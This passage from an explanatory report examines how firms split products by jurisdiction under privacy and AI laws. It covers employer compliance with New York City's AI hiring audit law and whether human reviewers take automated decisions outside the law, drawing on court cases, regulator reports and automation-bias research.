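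Even the temporary fall has more than one possible cause. The study had no unaffected group of sites for comparison, although Peukert and colleagues ruled out the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke two months earlier, as the whole explanation for the drop in requests to Facebook. They inferred each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic rankings, so an English-language site with a few European readers could have ended up in the last row even though the GDPR applied to it. Owners were also unsure whether the law covered them, because nobody yet knew how regulators would decide whether a foreign site was aiming at Europeans. Some may have removed trackers to avoid legal risk rather than to save the cost of a second version.

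Most of the reduction came from less popular websites, and the 599 sites in the global top thousand showed no clear drop. Small sites may have found it simplest to remove an advertising tool for everyone, while a large company could pay engineers to load it only for some visitors. This difference matters for rules on automated decisions because many employers buy their software from vendors and have no engineers who could maintain a local version.

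Frankenreiter accepts that a study of policies would miss changes of this kind. The two kinds of evidence are consistent if firms can limit a legal right to certain places with a sentence in a policy, but need engineering work to limit a change in their code the same way.

### Features that firms switch off in one place

A firm may also remove a single feature where it is risky and leave the rest of the product unchanged. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, so a feature with many users can create a very large liability.

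In January 2018 Google's Arts & Culture app became popular for matching users' selfies with faces in famous paintings, but Google did not offer the feature in Illinois or Texas, both of which have biometric laws. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois, because the toy recognises its owners' faces. Both companies gave up a small part of their market and kept the same product elsewhere.

Meta did the same in 2022 with some of the filters and avatars on its apps. It said the technology was not facial recognition and the Illinois and Texas laws did not cover it, but it turned the features off in both states to avoid lawsuits. A firm may therefore withdraw a feature it believes the law does not cover if a court could disagree and the damages would be large.

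Facebook had earlier treated its users differently under a policy that promised them the same thing. According to Frankenreiter, the company turned face recognition on by default for users outside the EU. Facebook's handling of consent for the feature was among the US Federal Trade Commission allegations that led to a $5 billion settlement in 2019. In November 2021, after agreeing to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit, Facebook announced that it would shut down the system everywhere and delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited wider concerns about the technology, so the shutdown can't be credited to Illinois alone. But a strict rule in one place might lead a company to drop a feature worldwide once the lawsuits cost more than the feature is worth.

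### AI models

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would change products sold outside Europe and influence other countries' laws. It also predicted that the EU would have more influence than the United States or China.

Developers have since varied their products by region in ways that show which changes are hard to make. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked access from the country for about a month. It restored the service after adding new notices and a form that let people in the EU object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI made these changes within weeks and kept the existing model.

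Other companies have delayed their European launches. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, while it answered questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. In June 2024 Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. European users received them in spring 2025. Both companies eventually launched in the EU, which shows that its market is attractive even though its rules are difficult.

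#### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer can't switch off a model in one region once people have downloaded it, so Meta relied on its licence instead. Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, included larger models that could interpret images as well as text. Its licence barred people living in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, from using those image models. They could still use the text-only models, and products that others had built with the image models. Meta applied a similar exclusion to Llama 4 in April 2025. The Chinese company Tencent has gone further, excluding the EU, Britain and South Korea in the licences for some of its Hunyuan models.

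Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was mainly about whether the GDPR allowed it to train models on Europeans' posts. It paused its plan in June 2024 after Ireland's regulator intervened, and began the training in May 2025. In the meantime it kept developing models with data from elsewhere. So a developer can split its training data by the location of the people who produced it, even if it builds a single model. Meta then withheld that model from Europe through its licence, which cost it little revenue because it gave its models away. A developer that sells access to its model would lose paying customers by doing the same.

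These exclusions suggest that when a product is hard to split, a firm may leave the strict market instead of applying the strictest rule everywhere. Meta did this with its image models, which could not easily exist in two forms. Bradford's condition about market size applies, but the relevant size is what the firm earns from the product in that market. For a free model, that may be close to nothing even if the region is rich.

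#### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In July, the European Commission had published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

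The signatures commit the companies only for models they offer in the EU, so they aren't evidence of worldwide compliance. Whether a practice spreads probably depends on when in a model's development it happens. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and changes it before release, customers in Texas get the changed model too. The copyright chapter asks developers to obey website owners' instructions about automated collection of their pages. A developer that collects its training data once will obey them for every customer or for none. By contrast, a developer can provide the required technical documentation only to regulators and business customers in Europe.

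The code's effect is hard to separate from what companies were already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and applied them to models they sold around the world. Their worldwide use of those frameworks after August 2025 therefore isn't a Brussels effect, unless the code made the frameworks stricter. Frankenreiter could compare privacy policies from before and after May 2018 because they were public, but most of the equivalent records for AI training aren't public.

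### Which parts of a product firms split

The cases suggest that which part of the product a law affects matters more than the cost of separating users. The table summarizes this pattern, but its last row relies on far fewer cases than the first.

| What the law affects | Cost of a local version | What firms have mostly done |
|---|---|---|
| Rights, notices and opt-outs | Low, if the firm knows roughly where the user is | Limited them to the strict market |
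| A separate feature, such as face matching | Low, because the firm can switch it off | Switched it off in the strict market, or occasionally everywhere |
| Code that runs for every visitor | Moderate, and higher for small firms | Made small changes for everyone, often temporary |
| A trained model | High | Sold one model everywhere, or delayed or withheld it in the strict market |

Three things can lead a firm to depart from the usual response. A company whose customers worry about privacy may extend rights it could easily have restricted, as the dating sites did. A company with staff in the strict market may also adopt that market's rules. And a large legal risk can make a firm withdraw a feature even when it doubts that the law applies.

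Developers can also vary a model more easily once it is trained. They can add a filter or change the model's instructions for one country, and OpenAI's changes for Italy were even smaller. Developers can therefore limit a label or refusal required by one country's law to that country, while a law about training data is more likely to affect customers elsewhere.

The hiring tool's vendor would probably divide its product along the same lines. It could show California's notice only to applicants in Los Angeles and send Colorado's explanation only to rejected applicants in Denver, because the application form already records which office is hiring. If the AI Act's data requirements led it to retrain the scoring model on more representative records, keeping the old model for the American offices would mean testing and updating two models. The vendor would more likely use the new model in all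 three cities, or sell Berlin the fixed formula and keep the trained model in Los Angeles and Denver.

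## What did employers do under New York City's AI hiring law?

Very few employers have published the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires, and outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke the law. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, so it is the closest thing to a real-world test of how companies respond when an AI hiring law depends on a loose definition.

### What the law requires

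The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool" that an employer uses to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, for jobs at a New York City office. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias and must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

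The audit compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and race. In an example from the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.979. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

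Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad audit result, although other discrimination laws still apply, and that the vendor isn't responsible for the audit.

### How the city's rules narrowed the definition

The City Council limited the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On an ordinary reading, the hiring tool's ranking substantially assists a recruiter who uses it to decide which applications to open. Under DCWP's narrower definition, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by a person or based on another factor.

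DCWP revised this definition between its first and second drafts to give it "greater focus". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the public comments which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

Suppose the company with the hiring tool opens a New York office. The table applies the rule to different accounts of how the company uses the ranking.

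| How the company says it uses the ranking | Does the law cover the tool? |
|---|---|
| The recruiter invites the top ten and opens nothing | Yes, because the ranking is the only factor |
| The ranking counts for 40%, experience for 30% and a writing test for 30% | Yes, because the ranking has the most weight |
| The ranking, experience and the writing test count equally | No |
| The recruiter picks ten people, and a manager replaces any whom the software ranked low | Yes, because the ranking overrules a person |
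| The recruiter considers the ranking "among other factors", with no fixed weights | The company has to judge for itself |

Most recruiters work as in the last row, so most employers can find a reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover them. The recruiter who opened some of the 200 applications considered other factors. The company could admit that the ranking alone eliminated the person in 140th place, or look at the process as a whole and say that the ranking never dominated the decision. The rule doesn't specify which view is right.

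Even with fixed weights, employers may be able to change whether the rule covers a tool, because the rule doesn't explain how to count criteria. The company in the second row could merge experience and the writing test into one criterion, "recruiter's assessment", worth 60%. The ranking would no longer have the most weight, though every applicant would get the same total as before. In Colorado, by contrast, the attorney general's August draft treated a score with equal weight as material.

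New York's law also covers a tool only if a computer chooses at least some of the inputs or their weights, so it would not cover a point formula that managers wrote, and neither does the EU's AI Act. The New York duties concern only people who have applied for a specific job. An employer therefore doesn't need an audit to search a database of CVs with software and invite the best matches to apply.

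### The search for audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues organised 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents as a job applicant might. The researchers compiled a list of employers mainly from the university's records of firms that had hired its recent graduates, then added leading internship providers and employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search. After removing firms with no likely connection to New York, they drew 391 at random.

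After an hour of training, the students spent up to thirty minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, between 24 October and 9 November 2023. They recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers discarded the mistakes. Only 31% of the documents that students recorded as audit reports were audit reports. The nonprofit Consumer Reports then emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed and found two more reports.

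| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 5% figure is probably higher than the share among similar employers, because the researchers' list included employers they knew had published audits. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants. The sample also leans towards firms that hire graduates for professional jobs, and the law had been in force for only a few months.

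#### Why silence doesn't prove a violation

The students might have found nothing on an employer's website for several reasons, only some of which are violations. The employer might not use a covered tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the definition excludes its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have paid for an audit and withheld the result. It might also have sent its notices by email or posted everything on a page the students never reached.

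Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", a term for what the public can know about an employer, not for partial compliance. They can count the employers that visibly complied but can't calculate a compliance rate, since nobody knows how many employers the law covers. The 14 audit reports would mean that 93% of covered employers had published if 15 of the 267 employers with New York openings used a covered tool, but 9% if 150 did.

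### Why so few employers published

The clearest evidence that the definition mattered is that 23 of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports said the law did not apply to them. The replies don't show whether each employer used no such software or used it and judged it out of scope. Some companies stated on their websites that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, but that doesn't exempt them if the tool outweighs every other criterion. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool, so a published audit doesn't prove that the law applied.

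Another employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reported that some employers had given up the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. These employers used a different hiring process in the city, much as Google withheld its face-matching feature from Illinois.

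Low use of scoring tools could partly explain why so few employers published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. But that software can store and sort applications without scoring anyone, so the gap greatly overstates how many audits are missing. Wright and colleagues found no reliable figure for how many employers use scoring tools, though surveys suggest that many do and that the number is growing.

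#### The risk of publishing

A lawyer might advise a client that publishing an audit is riskier than ignoring the law. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, and neither is likely to know the ratio unless the employer publishes it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. They cite a federal settlement in which the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 over software that rejected older applicants. That is less than the maximum fine, so their argument depends on the city being unlikely to impose a fine that large.

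Auditors gave more direct evidence in interviews for a companion study. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They also thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began, and did not reply when the researchers asked why.

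Gerchick and colleagues followed the published audits until November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because the reports in the Cornell study contained about thirty ratios each, and one low ratio is enough to include an audit in the 53%. Still, some employers published unfavourable numbers, so fear of lawsuits can't account for all the missing reports.

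### What the city enforced

The city gave employers little reason to worry about misreading the law. Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law when it passed. She said the agency had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

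The small number of complaints is weak evidence of whether employers complied. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which applicants are unlikely to know unless the employer has notified them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

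All 32 companies had already published audits. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that DCWP chose the companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP therefore reviewed employers that had accepted that the law covered them, but not those that had decided it didn't and published no audit. It also made little use of the city's technology office in deciding whether a tool met the law's definition, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

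The Comptroller found that DCWP could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had concluded that the law gave it no power to investigate without a complaint. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But an agency that waits for complaints would have little evidence of whether employers were obeying the law.

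Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and gains if employers fear enforcement, but their account matches the law firms' on the main findings.

#### A stricter agency in 2026

The city has since changed its approach to enforcement but has kept the 2023 definition. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner this year, and the agency has more money, more staff and a new research division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools.

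This change could help distinguish between the explanations. If many more employers publish audits in 2027 under the same definition, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the reason they hadn't done so before. If they still publish nothing after DCWP starts asking how they use their tools, more of them may have been outside the law's scope all along.

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which takes effect in October 2027, is based partly on New York's law but defines its central term differently. It regulates "automated employment decision" technology, covering output that is a substantial factor in a decision even if another factor weighs more. The bill requires notices but no bias audits.

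### What the audits reveal about the software

These studies examined only paperwork, so they can't show whether any vendor changed its product. The students saw only public web pages. Gerchick and colleagues read 44 reports containing 116 audits, but the reports rarely identify the software precisely. The team matched 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a 2024 successor. Where the ratios had changed, they often couldn't tell whether the vendor had altered the tool, because the reports gave no version number.

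Some published audits did only the minimum needed to comply. The rules let an auditor use test data when there are too few real applicants, and some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit can give an employer results to post without measuring how the tool treats anyone.

The law also gives vendors little reason to redesign a scoring model, because coverage depends mostly on how much weight each employer gives the score. Some vendors published audit reports instead, though they had no duty to do so. Wright and colleagues found 19 audit reports in the law's first month, five of them from vendors. Several employers later posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 employer reports in the main study included only 13 distinct ones.

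Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may encourage employers to rely less on automated scores. An employer that really cut the ranking's weight from 40% to a third would give applicants more of what the law was meant to protect, but its website would look the same as that of an employer that had only changed its description of the process.

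## Does adding a human reviewer take a system outside the law?

Where a law depends on human involvement, adding a reviewer takes a system outside it only if the reviewer actually weighs each case. European courts and regulators have refused to count reviews in which the person did little more than sign off, but they have few reliable ways to detect such reviews. Companies can therefore design products with the human-review test in mind. A vendor can build a screen that helps a recruiter read each application, or a button that approves fifty rejections at once, and its customers can describe either as human review.

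### When the score is already the decision

The EU's SCHUFA case shows that a human reviewer at the end of a process may come too late to take a system outside the law. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

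If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would be left to explain it. The agency that produced the score would owe no explanation, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give one. The court saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 of the GDPR by dividing the work this way. It held that the score is itself a decision where it "plays a determining role" in whether a bank lends.

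The CJEU applied Article 22's conditions, including the word "solely", to the score rather than to the loan refusal, even though a lender could point to the employee who signed the refusal. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. A computer had produced that probability, and it significantly affected the applicant because lenders drew strongly on it. On this reasoning, the employee's role matters only as evidence of how heavily the lender relied on the score. Even a well-trained employee with full authority would not change the result if a low score still led to refusal almost every time.

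The ruling depends heavily on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the EU court relied on this description. Another vendor, such as the maker of the hiring tool, could use its logs to argue that its customers depart from its scores more often, and the ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The gap in protection also arises because one company makes the score and another uses it. An employer that built its own tool would already hold the information an applicant wanted.

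### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in Uber's decision to permanently close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software applied dozens of rules to flag suspicious activity, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output. A district court had accepted this account in 2021.

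The appeal court rejected Uber's claim of human involvement for three of the drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. The fourth driver had a personal interview before Uber closed the account, which the court accepted as enough evidence of real human intervention. Uber used the same team and type of software in all four cases, and the difference was evidence that a person had talked to the driver.

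WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another case summary, reports that the risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown the team's checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court found no figures or examples showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and then decided their cases based on the conversation. A written protocol was therefore not enough. Uber had the records and needed to show what its reviewers had done in each case. An employer in Colorado must do the same to rebut the presumption of material influence.

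On the same day, the court ruled on requests by drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, to see information about its fraud scores, earnings profiles and allocation of rides. In its rulings on the two platforms, it treated several of these processes as automated decisions. In 2021, the drivers had won a district court order requiring Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe that as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

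Human review is hardly practical when software makes a new decision for every ride. In 2026 the foundation WIE International brought a collective claim against Uber, arguing that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides with no human intervention. If the courts agree that Article 22 covers those decisions, Uber would need to rely on one of the article's exceptions rather than human review.

#### The 2026 fine

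In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, the authority objected to Uber temporarily suspending drivers it suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivating drivers with low ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

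The notice does not mention permanent closures for fraud, which Uber said its risk team decided on. The regulator may have left those closures out of its case because people reviewed them, even though the appeal court had found the same kind of review inadequate for three drivers.

Uber disputes the findings. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. It also said it would appeal, Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, so companies now have a substantial financial reason to put a person somewhere in the process, whether or not that person improves the decision.

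### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. An employer that relies on a profiling score will therefore find it harder to claim that a person was meaningfully involved.

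The same act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". On a literal reading, a decision would fall outside this definition even if nobody ever used that opportunity.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a distinction that is useful for comparing such tests. A person is a "gate" if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution, like a recruiter who must click "reject", and a "switch" if the process runs by default but they can step in, like an officer who could intervene. Baum and Laux point out that a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine", so a person's position in the process doesn't show whether they exercised any judgment. The word "meaningful" in the ordinary UK test is there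 to address whether they did.

The minister responsible can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether particular cases count as having meaningful human involvement. These could change the definition for a whole industry without an amendment to the act.

#### What the regulator expects

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, an article from the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that a reviewer must:

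- look at the decision before it takes effect;
- have the power to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks; and
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer must do this for every person. Spot checks don't count because they leave some decisions unexamined. The work of the people who designed the system doesn't count either, because they finished it before anyone applied.

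The ICO compared this standard with practice in *Recruitment rewired* (2026), a report on more than thirty employers that volunteered to describe their automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

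In a case study from the report's chapter on *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager makes them. In a contrasting example, the rules on solely automated decisions don't apply because a recruiter reads every candidate's responses and score, can also consult CVs, and decides each case.

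The recruiter using the hiring tool resembles the manager in the first example, and the person ranked 140th would be in the red group. The ICO's view supports the reading that the law can cover a tool's use for one applicant and not for another.

The study was not an audit, and the report doesn't give the number of employers in each group. Companies that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than average, so misclassification could be more common elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

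Official statistics can undercount automated decision-making. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which only 1% of British businesses, and 10% of large ones, said they used it in 2024. It suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement and their owners call them "decision support". Employers in the recruitment study also used that label, and the regulator often thought it was wrong. The survey is therefore a better measure of how firms classify their systems than of how those systems work.

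### What real review costs

California's three conditions for human involvement (knowledge, review and authority) carry different costs. Training a recruiter to interpret the scores is largely a one-off expense. Giving the recruiter authority costs little on paper, but a recruiter who expects blame for overruling the software may not use it. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers must be confident that they won't be penalized for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

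Human review is expensive because each additional file takes up paid staff time. A recruiter handling 500 applications in an eight-hour day would have about 58 seconds for each, working without a pause. Setting aside ninety minutes for breaks and other work would leave about 47 seconds. In that time the recruiter has to open and read the application, interpret the score, compare the two, decide, and record the reasons. The table assumes the shorter day, with six and a half hours of review.

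| Time spent on each file | Files per recruiter per day | Recruiters needed for 500 files a day |
|---|---|---|
| 47 seconds | about 500 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 195 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 78 | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 39 | 13 |

California sets no minimum review time, and a recruiter can make a real decision in seconds when rejecting an applicant who lacks a required licence. But a recruiter who spends 47 seconds on every file would struggle to show that they analysed each score along with "other relevant information", especially if the file includes written answers or a work history.

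The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 833 hours, or 128 working days of 6.5 hours. In its *Key findings* chapter, the ICO observed a "tension" between efficiency and real human involvement among employers that wanted to stay outside the rules on automated decisions. This was most noticeable when they were rejecting people.

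### Software that a doctor can check

American medical law has a similar exemption, but it depends on what the software does rather than what the reviewer does. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from certain equipment. It must work with medical information, support a professional's choices about care, and let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. Exempt software avoids the clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may need before it goes on sale.

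The FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly in its September 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. It warned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. It treated software as a device if a doctor had to act too quickly to check the reasoning, or if the software gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. It also recommended that developers explain the software's inputs, logic and testing in plain language.

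Developers could therefore design for the exemption by showing several treatments instead of one. In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance to say it does not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Developers no longer need to list pointless alternatives, but they now have to judge when only one option is appropriate.

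The medical test doesn't depend on whether a particular doctor reviewed anything, so a vendor can meet it through design and labelling. A hiring-software vendor, by contrast, can't guarantee that a recruiter in Los Angeles will open the file. The medical exemption is more predictable for developers, but it protects patients only if doctors do the checking that the software makes possible.

It is hard to keep general-purpose chatbots from acting like regulated medical devices. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested two popular models in a range of clinical scenarios. Neither had FDA authorisation as a decision-support device, but both readily gave advice that would count as the output of such a device under the FDA's criteria. A company can limit a conventional program to a fixed list of options, but a language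 model's output changes with the user's question.

Software can also spread widely before anybody tests it independently. Wong and colleagues (2021) evaluated a sepsis warning tool that the health-records company Epic had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. Across 38,455 hospital stays at one medical centre, the tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients admitted. Doctors could ignore the alerts, but that could not help the patients the tool missed. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed sepsis-warning software as an example of a device.

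### Does the reviewer reduce harm?

Experiments have found that reviewers both accept bad advice and reject good advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%.

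Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. They selected white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or unbiased AI. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not the employers' own recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, so the figure may not transfer directly to a personnel department. But discrimination law would want a reviewer to correct biased recommendations, and the participants mostly failed to do so.

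Overriding the software can do harm as well. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. New hires stayed about 15% longer after the firms began testing. Managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner, which suggests that they acted more on bias or misjudgment than on useful private knowledge. But how long workers stay is a narrow measure of quality, and a test could predict it while treating some applicants unfairly.

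Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combinations did outperform people working without AI, which is what would matter to an employer deciding whether to buy the software. But a law that requires a reviewer to protect people from the software depends on the combination doing better than the AI alone. On average, it did better where people were more accurate than the AI and worse where the AI was more accurate.

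Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Humanwashing* that better models may lead to poorer outcomes when people are added. This would probably happen only where a reviewer replaces the model's correct answers with wrong ones. A reviewer who approves everything doesn't change the outcomes, whether the model is good or bad.

#### Green's review of oversight policies

Governments still rely on human reviewers despite this evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by public bodies. Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but that the evidence suggests they can't.

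Green's second objection is that a policy requiring a reviewer can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, and can let the agency and vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it.

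The evidence on reviewers' performance is stronger than the evidence for this second objection, which is about what oversight policies encourage and isn't backed by a count of agencies that bought worse software because of them. Another limit is that the survey covers government, where a caseworker may have more time and legal training than a recruiter with 500 files.

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a human in the loop, as "greenwashing" makes a product look environmentally friendly. The product and the process may not have changed at all. An employer that describes its red rejections as "human-reviewed" could be humanwashing, and if it believes the description, it may also omit the safeguards that the law requires. The ICO found that employers that thought they weren't making automated decisions hadn't put the required safeguards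 in place, though many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

### When review improves decisions

Reviewers do better when they have relevant information that the software lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% outperformed it on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to use relevant private information more and to overreact less to striking details. An average across all reviewers can therefore hide a minority who do better than the algorithm.

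Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some scores incorrectly, and staff were not told about the errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the details of the call and the family's records.

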